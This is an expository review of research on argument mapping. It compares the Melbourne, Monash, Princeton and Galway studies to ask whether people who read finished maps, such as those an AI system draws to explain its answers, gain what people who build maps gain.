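# Evaluating an Argument Map Built by Someone Else Versus Building One Oneself

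## What an argument map is, and what its author decides

An argument map is a diagram of reasoning that puts claims in boxes and uses lines to show which claims support or oppose others. Teachers of critical thinking use these maps to train university students, and intelligence analysts have trained with them too. More recently, developers have started using them to show people how an AI system reached its answer. Students mostly build their own maps, while people checking an AI system mostly read maps the AI has drawn, so we can't assume that reading a map has the same benefits as building one.

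Richard Whately diagrammed arguments in the 1820s and John Henry Wigmore mapped legal reasoning in 1913, according to *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* by Davies, Barnett and van Gelder. Dedicated software arrived in the 1990s and made the maps much less tedious to draw. A line on an argument map always means that one claim is a reason for or against another. Lines on a mind map join ideas that someone associates with each other, and lines on a concept map can show many kinds of relation between concepts.

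### The parts, on a small example

Suppose a town is arguing about an old bridge. One resident wants it closed to lorries, because its cracks widened this year and because lorries have another route. A haulier replies that the detour adds 40 minutes to deliveries. Laid out as a map, with each claim indented under the one it bears on, the dispute looks like this:

- The town should close the old bridge to lorries.
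  - Reason: The cracks in the bridge widened this year. + Widening cracks mean that the bridge is overloaded.
  - Reason: Lorries have another route.
  - Objection: The detour adds 40 minutes to deliveries.
    - Rebuttal: Hauliers can send urgent deliveries over the bridge by van.

Each box holds a claim, which is a single statement that somebody could accept or reject. "Close the bridge!" is a demand, so it cannot go in a box. The claim at the top is the contention, or conclusion. A reason is one or more claims that together support another claim. The two statements about cracks form one reason because neither supports the contention without the other. Claims that depend on each other in this way are called co-premises. If a surveyor finds that the cracks have not widened, the whole reason about cracks fails, but the reason about the other route is unaffected.

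An objection is a claim, or a set of claims, that counts against something. Davies and colleagues use "rebuttal" to mean an objection to an objection, but other writers use the word differently. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used it for a condition that restricts an inference. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, describe an AI system that turns text into argument diagrams, and they use "rebuttal" for a direct attack on a claim. They distinguish this from an undercut, in which the objector accepts the claim but disputes the inference drawn from it. "Frost widened the cracks" is an undercut in this sense, because the objector agrees that the cracks widened but denies that overload follows. On the map above, this objection can be aimed at the co-premise about overload. If the author had left that co-premise out, the objection could only be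 aimed at the line representing the inference.

### What the author settles

Whoever builds an argument map has to use judgment in deciding which claims to include, how to word them, how to connect them, what to leave unstated and how to lay it all out. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, remarks that mapping the argument in a short text can be surprisingly hard even for philosophers.

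The map's author first decides what to include. The resident may also have complained about noise, or mentioned that the haulier sits on the council, and the author must judge whether either remark belongs to the argument. The author must also decide whether two sentences make the same point, in which case Davies and colleagues would merge them. Wording matters as much. "Widening cracks mean overload" is a far stronger claim than "widening cracks can be a sign of overload", and a reader who sees only the box cannot tell which of them the resident asserted. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems made this sort of mistake when they restated arguments. In the paper's illustration, a premise about one cold medicine becomes a premise about all medicines. The systems also dropped premises that the conclusion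 needed and kept rhetorical padding.

Then the author draws the lines between claims. The haulier's 40 minutes could count directly against closing the bridge, or it could count against the reason about the other route, because a route that slow is hardly an alternative. In the second version the objection doesn't affect the reason about cracks, and the case for closure looks much stronger. The author also decides whether claims are co-premises or independent reasons. Davies and colleagues suggest asking whether the conclusion could still follow if one of the claims were missing or false, and report that students find the distinction hard.

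The decision about what to leave unstated is the easiest for a reader to overlook, because the omitted claim isn't on the map. Davies and his co-authors teach a "Rabbit Rule" for finding such omissions, which says that an important term may appear in a conclusion only if it also appears in the premises, just as no rabbit should come out of an empty hat. A companion rule requires any other term in one premise to appear in another. The reason about cracks fails both rules, because "lorries" appears in the contention but in neither co-premise, and "overloaded" appears only in one co-premise. The argument needs something like "The town should close an overloaded bridge to lorries", which an engineer might dispute if queues of cars do most of the damage.

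A good part of a careful argument map comes from its author. Ryu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rewrite 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and AI-written texts as lists of premises with a conclusion. The average reconstruction had about eight premises, and about 41% of them were implicit, meaning not stated in the source text. The share is probably lower in an ordinary map, because the system had to make nearly every argument deductively valid (if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true), and it could always do so by adding a premise to the effect that if all the others are true, the conclusion follows.

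Two competent authors can make these choices differently without either being wrong. In *DeepA2*, Betz and Richardson (2021) give two reconstructions of a two-sentence text that opposes destroying human embryos because killing innocent human beings is wrong. One includes the premise "The human embryo is an innocent human being". The other replaces it with the premise that if killing the innocent is wrong, so is killing an embryo. They treat the two as equally legitimate, but the first makes the weak point easier to find because it puts the contested claim about the embryo's status in its own box, while the second makes it part of a conditional.

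The author also decides the layout. By convention, the contention goes at the top, more general claims go above more specific ones, and claims of similar generality go side by side. Software can hide branches until the reader chooses to see them.

When someone else builds a map, they make all of these decisions before the reader sees it. For example, the system in *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instructs an AI model to turn a question and its answer into an argument map, so the conclusion is fixed before the map is drawn. The instructions tell the model to use the fewest boxes that keep every logical step and to draw a separate line from each premise, so the map cannot group co-premises. On such a map, the two statements about cracks would look like independent reasons, and the case for closing the bridge would seem to rest on three reasons instead of two. The system then shortens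 each box to a few words and shows the full sentence when the reader hovers over it.

### Four things to do with a map, five things to measure

Reading an argument map means taking in its claims and following the lines between them. Evaluating it means judging whether each claim is true and whether each connection is justified. Completing it, as in a completion task, means filling in boxes that the author left blank. Building one means working out the claims and connections oneself, from a text or from one's own thinking. These activities overlap, since a builder has to read and an evaluator may add a missing premise, but an experiment on one of them gives little evidence about the others unless it compares them.

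These activities also have several kinds of benefits, but studies that report benefits of maps often measure only one or two.

| Outcome | A test of it, using the bridge |
|---|---|
| Recall | With the map gone, list the reasons for closing the bridge. |
| Comprehension | Say what would follow if the cracks had not widened. |
| Performance on the task at hand | With the map in view, judge whether the argument justifies closure. |
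| Transfer | Weeks later and without any map, judge a new argument about closing a school. |
| Error detection | Notice that nothing connects the overload to lorries. |

Transfer generally means doing better on new problems after the diagram or tool is no longer available. Error detection is noticing that an argument contains a mistake, and localization, which is harder, is identifying the step where the mistake lies. A person who objects to everything will detect every error, so the number of errors caught means little without the number of false alarms, which are reports of an error in an argument that has none. When an AI system supplies the argument, another important measure is over-trust, the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts.

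Psychologists have long known that performance and transfer can differ. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which what people did during practice was a poor guide to what they could do later. In a 1969 study of ladder climbing, one group rested more than it practised and another practised more than it rested. The group that rested more climbed more rungs during training, but the other group had caught up by a later test. In other experiments, the conditions that produced the most errors in practice also produced the most learning. *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) makes a related distinction between effects *with* a tool, which occur while a person is using it, and effects *of* a tool, which remain when the person works without it. Perkins takes this distinction from *Partners in Cognition*, a 1991 article he wrote with Gavriel Salomon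 and Tamar Globerson. A calculator has large effects while someone is using it and perhaps none afterwards. An argument map could have either kind of effect, or both.

### The worry about finished maps

An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept an AI system's output. A rationale is the reasoning the system displays to support its answer, and it can take the form of an argument map.

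1. Training in argument mapping improves critical thinking.
2. The improvement comes from building maps.
3. Overseers who receive finished maps do not build them.
4. So these overseers miss the improvement.
5. So these overseers will catch fewer errors in the arguments they review.

The claim that training works has the most evidence behind it. Van Gelder pooled before-and-after tests from 26 studies of mapping courses and estimated an effect size (the difference or gain divided by the standard deviation of scores) of about 0.7.

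It is much less certain that the improvement comes from building maps. That is a natural guess, because the common exercises in these courses all have students produce something: a map of a given text, a map of their own argument, or prose written from a map. But the students also evaluate arguments, get feedback from instructors and practise a great deal, and van Gelder says there has been little research on why mapping works. One mechanism he suggests is that working with maps gives learners mental templates for argument structures. Reading many good maps might do that too.

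Premise 3 is close to true by definition, although a completion task would make it less clear-cut. The intermediate conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3, at least for overseers who have not already taken a mapping course.

The last step breaks the Rabbit Rule, because "errors in the arguments they review" appears in the conclusion but in none of the premises. The premises concern a lasting skill, acquired over a semester and tested on new problems, while the conclusion concerns an argument the overseer is reviewing now, with a map beside it. Connecting the two requires another premise, such as "whoever misses the lasting gain does worse on the argument at hand, whatever display that person has in view". The final clause of that premise is doubtful, since an untrained overseer with a clear map might well catch more errors than a trained one with four dense paragraphs.

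The phrase "fewer errors" also leaves the comparison unstated. The premises are relevant to a comparison with overseers who have spent months building maps. They don't show whether an overseer does worse with a finished map than with the same argument in prose, and a designer of such a system usually has to choose between those two.

The conclusion could still be true for a reason unrelated to lasting skill. A builder who has to connect the cracks to the lorries may discover that no claim connects them, whereas a reader may accept a line already drawn. But a builder can also misread the text, tire halfway through, or repair the argument while mapping it and so miss the fault. These are guesses about the task at hand, and only experiments on that task can settle them. Such experiments would give people the same arguments, vary who builds the map, and count errors caught and false alarms while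 the arguments are still in front of them.

### Same information, different effort

There is good theoretical reason to think a finished map could help with the task at hand, even if it teaches nothing. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two ways a text and a diagram can be equivalent. They are *informationally* equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are *computationally* equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from either one is also quick and easy from the other. A diagram and a paragraph can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

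Larkin and Simon divide the work of using a display into search (finding the relevant items), recognition (seeing that they match a known rule) and inference (drawing the conclusion). They modelled a problem-solver working on a geometry proof described by 48 elements. To find one element in an unordered list, the solver checks 48/2 = 24 on average. A typical rule of inference needs about 10 elements, so the solver checks roughly 10 × 24 = 240. In the diagram, those 10 elements sit together in one or two places, so the solver checks only 24 or 48. Recognition is also easier with the diagram, because anyone can see which angles lie between two parallel lines once the lines are drawn. Inference hardly changes, since both versions of the proof took the same four geometric steps. These figures come from a formal model, not from timing people.

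Carried over to argument maps, the analysis suggests a fairly specific expectation. A reader who wants to know what depends on the measurement of the cracks must hunt through the prose, but can follow a single line on the map. So the map should make it easier to find which claims bear on which. It should do much less for the judgment that widening cracks mean overload, because the reader has to make that judgment from knowledge of bridges, and the layout does not supply any. Nor can layout restore a premise that the author left out of both versions. Wang and colleagues' system is a convenient place to test this, because it generates the text and the map from one underlying structure, so differences in how people do should come mostly from the form of the display. (Mostly, because the shortened boxes show less at a glance than the prose does.)

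The "sometimes" in Larkin and Simon's title covers two conditions. A diagram helps only if it groups together the information its user needs at the same time, which drawing boxes does not guarantee, and only if the user knows how to use it. Larkin and Simon mention physics professors who complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and reply that a diagram is largely useless to students who have never learned to draw inferences from one. An overseer who does not know that a reason fails if any of its co-premises does will see the reason about cracks as just two boxes. Lasting skill may therefore matter to the task at hand after all, since a person who has built many maps has probably also learned to read them.

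## Courses in which students build maps: how large the gains are and what might cause them

Most of the evidence that building maps leaves people with a lasting skill goes back to one first-year course at the University of Melbourne, "Critical Thinking: The Art of Reasoning". In 1999 the philosopher Tim van Gelder began to rebuild it around argument mapping, under the name Reason!. He based the redesign on the work of the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who holds that people in any field become experts through thousands of hours of "deliberate practice". In this kind of practice, learners repeat graded exercises that target particular weaknesses until they master them, while a coach corrects their mistakes. Van Gelder expected students to improve much more this way than in most reasoning courses, which explain reasoning to them.

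### The Melbourne course

*Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004) describes a 12-week course taken by about 150 students a year, with two lectures and a tutorial each week. The tutorials took place in a computer room, where students often worked in groups of three or four with a program called Reason!Able. The program draws the boxes and lines, restricts what a student can do with them and offers some hints. In nearly every exercise, students built or altered a map. One of the simplest exercises used a two-sentence internet posting, which argued that the United States had not declared war on Al Qaeda because states declare war on states and Al Qaeda isn't one. Students had to map this reasoning, then use colours and icons on the map to show how good they thought it was.

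Students checked their own work against model maps, and tutors commented on some of the homework. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy describes teaching the course as an outsider in 2002 and finding that marking was the bottleneck. Each homework set had about six problems, and the tutors had time to mark two. In tutorials, groups also showed their maps on a screen for everyone to discuss.

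To measure progress, the Melbourne team gave students the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the semester. It has 34 multiple-choice questions and no maps. Twardy's example of a typical question gives a rule about who eats out when Mark is late for dinner and asks what must be true. Roughly half the class took one of the test's two versions first and the rest took the other, and they swapped at the end. The better of each student's two scores counted for 5% of the course grade, so that students would try equally hard both times.

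In the 2002 and 2003 classes, 232 students took both tests, and their average rose from 18.82 to 22.40. Dividing that gain of 3.58 by 4.46, the standard deviation given in the test's manual, yields an effect size of 0.80. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 79th.

There is a little evidence that the gain lasts. Donohue, van Gelder and colleagues (2002), in *Reason! Project Studies, 1999-2002*, retested 20 of the 2001 students more than nine months after the course ended. Their average score had risen from 19.3 to 23.7 over the semester and was still 23.7 at the follow-up. But they were volunteers from a class of 114, perhaps the ones who had kept using what they learned. The test also has only two versions, so they were taking one of them for the second time.

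### What remains after subtraction

In 2015, van Gelder pooled 26 before-and-after studies and found an average gain of 0.7, with larger classes given more weight. The average was 0.85 in the 15 courses he classed as high-intensity, where mapping was the main activity, students had a lot of mapping homework and the instructors were highly proficient at mapping.

These figures include any gains students made by growing older, being at university and taking the test twice. Since the pooled figure covers only mapping students, van Gelder had to take his comparisons from other studies. For an ordinary semester at university he used 0.11, from Álvarez Ortiz's 2007 master's thesis, *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, which he supervised (the thesis itself gives 0.12). For critical-thinking teaching in general he used 0.34, from a 2008 review in which Philip Abrami and colleagues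 pooled 117 studies. The table shows the pooled gain minus each of these baselines, along with a third baseline that van Gelder and his Melbourne colleagues used in 2004.

| Gain to subtract | What it stands for | Left of 0.70 (all 26 studies) | Left of 0.85 (15 high-intensity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | An average semester at university | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | A first-year semester without deliberate practice | 0.40 | 0.55 |
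| 0.34 | Critical-thinking teaching in general | 0.36 | 0.51 |

For the Melbourne students, 0.30 is probably the better baseline. Álvarez Ortiz averaged over students at every stage of their degrees, and she notes that the biggest gains may come in the first year, which is when students took the Melbourne course. Van Gelder and colleagues got their 0.3 partly from a 1963 study in which students gained 0.67 over their first year. The Melbourne team's comparison data also fit this baseline. In 2001 Donohue and colleagues gave the same test to students in three other courses, one of them ordinary first-year philosophy, and found gains of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.34. Subtracting 0.3 from Melbourne's 0.8 leaves about half a standard deviation, which is about as much as a whole undergraduate degree adds, according to an estimate van Gelder and colleagues cite.

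Abrami's 0.34 averages over very different kinds of teaching. Álvarez Ortiz is a closer match because she compared one-semester critical-thinking courses in philosophy departments. Students gained 0.34 in courses without mapping (the same number by coincidence), 0.68 in courses with mapping, and 0.78 in courses with lots of mapping practice. But van Gelder's team had collected much of her data, so this is hardly an independent check on his results.

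The Melbourne course also had something close to a control group, largely by accident. In the first semester of 1999 van Gelder taught it in the traditional way, and his 46 students gained 0.02 standard deviations on a different test, the Watson-Glaser. In the next semester 53 students used a prototype of Reason! and gained 0.39. The department, teacher and test were the same, but the students were different and the teacher was now trying out his own invention.

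Enthusiasm of that sort can raise results by itself. Twardy suspected it had when he came over from Monash University, whose philosophers had accepted a challenge to compare gains and lost. He describes himself as a novice teacher who taught the first half of the course badly, but his students still gained 0.72, so van Gelder's personal involvement is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

### What comes along with building

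The course very probably works, but the Melbourne students did much more than build maps. According to the software's logs, they spent about ten hours using Reason!Able over the semester. They also studied model maps, looked at other groups' maps on the screen, evaluated arguments, got corrections from tutors and sat an exam after each of the four modules. Much of this work was reading and judging maps other people had made.

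Van Gelder admits that "little research has been done" on the causes and points out that nobody had run a large randomised trial in which otherwise similar courses differ only in whether they use mapping. Universities find it hard to offer two versions of a course and assign students to them at random, and keeping everything else equal would also be hard.

Twardy concedes the lack of control groups but argues by elimination that mapping is the key. The gains held up when the teacher changed, and the course materials had also changed a great deal over the years of high gains. He therefore credits the method, which consists of mapping, practice and a clear structure. He singles out mapping because he expects that some traditional courses, especially those based on formal logic, already match Reason! for practice and structure without matching its gains. But he didn't measure how much practice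 those courses involve, and he says he could be wrong. His argument also leaves out feedback. Students can see which line is in the wrong place by comparing their map with a model map, which is much harder to do with two essays.

Students who practiced more tended to improve more. Across both years, the hours that students spent in the software correlated with their gains at 0.31, so hours account for about a tenth of the variation in gains. Van Gelder and colleagues had expected a stronger relationship and suggest that imprecise records may have weakened it. For the 2002 class, Donohue and colleagues split the students with reliable records at the median of 8.84 hours. The lighter users gained 2.38 points and the heavier users 5.17.

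When the same 47 students are split into four groups by how much they used the software, the gains do not rise steadily. From the lightest users to the heaviest, they were 3.17, 1.58, 4.23 and 6.40 points. The lightest users gained about 0.7 standard deviations, although they averaged only about three hours in the software all semester. That group had only 12 students, so the figure is very uncertain, but students may be able to gain a lot from the course without building many maps.

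The students also chose their own hours, so the heavy users may have differed from the others in ways that affected their gains. There is little evidence that they were keener. In the 2002 sample, students' ratings of their own motivation and effort had almost no correlation with their gains (-0.02 and -0.01), though effort correlated weakly (0.19) once the 2003 class was added. Comparing whole courses doesn't separate the possible causes either, because van Gelder's high-intensity courses combined more mapping with more homework and more skilled instructors.

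When teachers elsewhere tried mapping and got weaker results, van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, replied that they had left out the practice. He calls the full method LAMP, for Lots of Argument Mapping Practice, and warns against treating mapping as a magic bullet. The reply is reasonable, since students usually learn more with more practice. It would be more convincing with a count of the hours in the weaker courses, because without one a critic can't tell whether the students practiced too little or the method failed. In replying this way, he also concedes that drawing maps does little by itself. He thinks mapping makes each hour of practice more effective, and testing that would require comparison with a course that had as many hours of practice but no maps.

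### Courses with a comparison group

Monash ran something like this comparison over five semesters. Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009), in *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*, taught a critical-thinking course in five versions, keeping the content as constant as they could, and gave the California test before and after each one. For the first version they wrote their own mapping program. A student highlights a stretch of text and clicks a button such as "Conclusion" or "Co-premise", and a green tick or a red cross appears at once. The five versions gave these gains:

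| Version of the Monash course | Students | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping exercises with automatic feedback | 43 | 0.45 |
| Peer instruction | 40 | 0.40 |
| Mapping exercises in Reason!Able, without automatic feedback | 41 | 0.22 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |
| Exercises in looking for evidence against one's own view | 49 | 0.14 |

In peer instruction, the lecturer stops to ask a multiple-choice question and the students vote with flash cards. If they disagree, they spend a minute or two trying to persuade their neighbours, then vote again.

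Students built maps in two of these versions. Without automatic feedback, they gained about as much as students in the standard course. With automatic feedback, they gained more, even though they had less to construct because they could only select sentences already in the text and chose unstated premises from a list. This is the opposite of what one would expect if building maps caused the gains. Students taught with peer instruction, which added no mapping exercises, gained nearly as much.

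These differences could easily be due to chance. Only the gains of 0.45 and 0.40 are statistically distinguishable from zero, and Butchart and colleagues say the samples are too small to compare the versions reliably. Each version also ran in a different semester with different students. Van Gelder could fairly add that the students who had automatic feedback mapped for only five to seven hours in total, against about ten at Melbourne. His complaint would also apply to the Reason!Able group if they mapped no longer than that. The test didn't count towards the grade at Monash either, so some students may not have tried very hard the second time.

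Students in some other courses made decent gains even though they built few or no maps. Butchart and colleagues cite a course at McMaster University where students gained 0.49 using software made up largely of multiple-choice quizzes. Its mapping exercises were completion tasks, in which students dragged sentences into a diagram whose structure was already provided. Hitchcock (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, reviewed the whole field and found the largest gains mainly in courses that focus on computer-assisted mapping. But he also reports two recent meta-analyses suggesting that the most effective approach may be a unit of critical thinking inside an ordinary subject, with a specially trained instructor, discussion, a problem to work on and coaching. Much of what Reason! students got, apart from the maps, fits that description.

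Only one of these comparisons tested mapping against another way of laying out an argument. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011), in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, divided 81 psychology students into three groups, which received training in argument mapping, training in hierarchical outlining, or no training. After eight weeks, both trained groups did better than the untrained group on inductive reasoning. The mapping group also did better than the untrained group on evaluation, and the outlining group did better than it on analysis. The mapping and outlining groups did not differ significantly.

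This may mean that boxes and lines add little to what students get from working out the structure of an argument, since an outline also shows structure, by indenting. The trial may also have been too small. With 27 students in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which would be a very large advantage for one note-taking format over another. It could have missed a smaller but worthwhile advantage.

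In a second trial, *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012) compared an eight-week online course taught through mapping with no instruction. They tested 74 students with the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, and those who took the course gained more overall and more in argument analysis. The trial adds a control group and a different test to the evidence for mapping courses, but it can't show which part of the teaching mattered, because the control group had none.

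The most impressive result with a comparison group comes from Princeton. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, taught a 15-student first-year seminar seven times between 2013 and 2017. In class, small groups mapped passages from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, while three instructors went round the room. Every week the students also mapped new texts, showed the instructors unfinished maps, revised them and got detailed written comments, often with a model solution. Cullen and colleagues designed the course to provide at least ten hours of practice a week, roughly what a Reason! student did in the software in a whole semester.

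The test consisted of logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The 105 seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the semester than at the start, while a control group of 56 other first-year students improved by 0.48. The difference corresponds to an effect size of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. A grader who didn't know who had written what also marked essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a large philosophy lecture course on the same readings. The seminar students did better, with an effect size of 0.87.

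Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random, but most of the controls they recruited had wanted to join the seminar and hadn't got a place. This partly addresses the worry that the seminar students were keener. But the controls had no special training in argument analysis, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the maps and how much from an intensive course with a lot of personal attention. For the first four weeks, instead of building maps from scratch, the seminar students filled in blanks in maps the instructors had made, with less and less of the map supplied as they went on.

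### Whether the tests can be trusted

Most of these figures come from the California test, which has a poor reputation. According to Cullen and colleagues, its questions are not very consistent with one another, it is unclear what it measures, and its two versions differ in difficulty but share some identical or barely altered questions. They also cite studies in which students took both this test and LSAT questions after mapping courses, and the effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large. If that ratio held for all the studies van Gelder pooled, the 0.7 would shrink to roughly 0.25. Nobody has shown that it does, and the Princeton result suggests that a more intensive course can produce a large gain on the LSAT too.

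In her Melbourne doctoral thesis, *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, van der Brugge (2018) argues that definitions of critical thinking are too vague to guide teaching or testing. She also argues that most of the tests fail the usual technical standards, and that even the reliable ones may measure little more than intelligence or careful reading. She reviews the Melbourne Critical Thinking Project, which in 2011 and 2012 combined mapping with other proven teaching techniques in the hope of dramatic gains, but produced mixed results that were hard to interpret. She still thinks the case for mapping is clearer than for any other method, but attributes its success to its "use as a mediator in pedagogy", meaning that it helps teaching and learning happen.

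Van Gelder and colleagues had already pointed out that the California questions look nothing like mapping exercises, so the course can't simply be coaching students for the test. That is a fair answer to the charge of coaching, but it doesn't show what the test measures. The Melbourne team also had students write short essays before and after the course, and markers scored them without knowing which were which. Students' essays improved too, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. For the 2000 class, one marker's scores gave a gain of 0.54 and another's gave 1.13 for the same essays.

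The best answer is the Princeton study, which van der Brugge co-authored. It used LSAT questions, which are much more reliable than the California test, and scores on them predict academic success. A test of intelligence or reading would predict academic success too, so this doesn't show that the LSAT measures critical thinking. But the seminar students improved and the controls barely did, so the seminar improved whatever the LSAT measures. If that is careful reading, van der Brugge would be content, since she recommends dropping "critical thinking" as a goal and using tools like maps to teach students to read well and to understand the basic structure of arguments.

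### No group that only read

None of these courses had a group that only read finished maps. A study could make this comparison by giving two groups the same lectures, texts, hours and feedback. One group would map each text, while the other would spend that time judging whether the argument in a finished map holds up. Both would later take a test without maps. If the readers did as well as the builders, mapping courses would still be worth taking, but an overseer who had only ever read maps might have missed very little by not building them.

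Cullen and colleagues announced a laboratory study that would have partly addressed what causes the gains. Beginners would learn argument analysis from examples in either diagrams or prose, then answer questions about new texts with a finished diagram or a matching verbal description beside them. Because participants read diagrams but don't build them, this design tests whether a diagram is better to read than prose. The Galway researchers Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart have also tested this by measuring what people remember.

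## Reading a finished map instead of prose: the Galway experiments

People remember more of an argument just after studying a finished map of it than after studying it in prose, but the advantage is modest and seems to fade within a week. Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart found this in four experiments with first-year students in Galway. The experiments prompted their later training trials. In three of the four, students only read, so they were closer to an overseer's position than students on a mapping course are, except that they were preparing for a memory test.

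### Six versions of one argument

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010), in *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think. They took the argument from a huge map that Robert Horn published in 1999 and cut it down to 30 or 50 claims, with the longer version adding 20 claims to the same 30. Each student received one version in one of three forms: prose, a black-and-white map, or a map with reasons in green and objections in red. The students had never used argument maps on a course, but a lecture two weeks earlier had introduced the maps to them. The experimenters then collected the materials and gave everyone the same two tests.

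In the recall test, students had to supply the reason or objection attached to a claim. One item gave the claim that computers can't reason scientifically as humans do, followed by "But" and some blank lines. The answer was that Dendral, an early AI program, had already done so by working out how to make unknown chemical compounds. The test had 14 blanks, worth two points each. Dwyer's doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (2011), includes the marking rules, which gave one point to a student who wrote only Dendral's name and the reference.

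In the comprehension test, students sorted 12 statements from the material into reasons for the central claim, "Computers can think", and objections to it. The thesis gives the average scores on both tests:

| Studied from | Recall, 30 claims (of 28) | Recall, 50 claims (of 28) | Sorting, 30 claims (of 12) | Sorting, 50 claims (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 6.36 | 2.76 | 7.28 | 6.45 |
| Black-and-white map | 7.60 | 4.28 | 6.86 | 6.86 |
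| Coloured map | 7.87 | 5.13 | 6.47 | 6.74 |

Both kinds of map led to better recall than prose, with effect sizes of about 0.3, and colour made no reliable difference. With 30 claims, the coloured map raised scores by 1.5 points, which is less than one complete answer out of 14. The number of claims mattered more than the format. Students who studied 50 claims did much worse than students who studied 30, although the questions covered only the 30 claims that everyone had seen.

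On the sorting test, the format made no reliable difference, and nobody did well. A student who knows *k* of the 12 answers and guesses the rest can expect a score of 6 + *k*/2, so an average of 7 means that students knew about two.

### What the two tests can't detect

The sorting test is harder than it looks. One statement was that randomisation sacrifices responsibility. This is an objection to the idea that machines could have free will by choosing at random. That idea is a reply to the objection that computers have no free will, which is an objection to the claim that computers can think. To sort the statement, a student has to count the objections on the path from it up to the central claim. It is a reason if the number is even and an objection if the number is odd. Here there are three, so it's an objection. This is easy with the map in view, but the students had to do it from memory.

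The map may even have misled the students. "Emotional beings require a limbic system" is a reason for thinking that machines can't have emotions, so it would normally sit in a green box, but it counts as an objection to the claim that computers can think. Going by the wording of the prose version, the box colour conflicts with the correct answer for eight of the 12 statements, so students who remembered the colour could easily have answered wrongly. That would fit the low score of 6.47 for the coloured map with 30 claims, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Because everyone scored close to what they would get by guessing, the test can't show that maps don't help people understand arguments.

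Neither test measures whether someone can detect a bad inference. The experimenters planted no errors and never asked students whether a reason supported its claim. A student could get full marks for repeating a poor reply. One of the later experiments used an argument about gun control, which claimed that thousands of children die in gun accidents every year. Students earned two points for recalling the objection that more children die by drowning or in accidents with bikes and space heaters, even though this doesn't contradict the claim. A student who noticed the problem and left the line blank would have got no points.

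The experimenters also took the maps away before testing anyone. Larkin and Simon's analysis suggests that diagrams mainly help people find things while looking at them, and an overseer would normally keep the map on the screen. The Galway tests did not measure that advantage, so they may understate how useful a map is during a review. They may also overstate it, because an overseer who can look up a claim has less need to remember it.

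### Another topic and a week's delay

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) reported three more experiments in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping*. In the first, 131 students studied the 30-claim version of the argument about computers for ten minutes, some in a lecture hall and some alone in a booth. In the hall, map readers scored 7.97 out of 28 on recall and prose readers 5.80, a difference of half a standard deviation. In the booths, the scores were 6.18 and 4.29. So the map's advantage doesn't depend on sitting in a class, although both groups remembered less when alone.

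On the sorting test, map readers averaged 6.58 in the hall and 6.54 in the booths, against 7.08 and 7.44 for prose readers. Prose readers scored higher in both places, but the differences were not statistically significant. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the students, knowing that a test was coming, memorised the material without trying to understand it, and guessed when they weren't sure. They also think the students may have needed more training in mapping. Students with better verbal reasoning did better on the sorting test (a correlation of 0.45), so the scores weren't pure noise.

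The second experiment changed the topic to whether aggression has biological causes and allowed 15 minutes. This time 286 students took the recall test, which had 12 blanks and a maximum score of 24, and 199 of them came back a week later to answer the same questions in a different order.

| | Prose | Finished map |
|---|---|---|
| 30 claims, same day | 7.76 | 10.83 |
| 30 claims, a week later | 6.28 | 7.58 |
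| 50 claims, same day | 5.26 | 6.47 |
| 50 claims, a week later | 3.94 | 4.05 |

With 30 claims, map readers led by 3.07 on the day, about three-quarters of a standard deviation and the largest lead that any map readers had in these experiments. A week later, they had no significant advantage with either size of argument. Map readers forgot more than prose readers did, although Dwyer and colleagues had predicted that they would forget more slowly because they would have stored the argument both as words and as a picture.

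Some of the map readers' advantage may have lasted a week. With 30 claims, they were still 1.30 points ahead, or about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that a comparison between two groups of about 50 students would usually miss. With 50 claims, the lead had practically vanished, but that comparison is less trustworthy because 36 of the 77 students who studied the large map didn't return, compared with between a fifth and a third of the students in each of the other three groups. If those who didn't return differed from those who did, the averages could be too high or too low.

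### Filling in the blanks

In the third experiment, 136 students had five minutes to read a prose text with 30 claims about the US Supreme Court's decision to uphold the right to bear arms, and another 20 minutes to work on it in one of three ways. One group received a map of the argument with 12 of its 30 boxes blank and filled them with the missing sentences from the text. Another did the same with an indented outline that had 12 blank lines. The third summarised the text on an empty sheet of paper. The experimenters then collected all the materials and gave a recall test with a maximum score of 24. Students who had filled in the map averaged 9.42, those who had filled in the outline 7.76, and those who had written a summary 4.84. Both groups that filled in blanks scored significantly higher than the summarisers, but the difference between those two groups was not significant.

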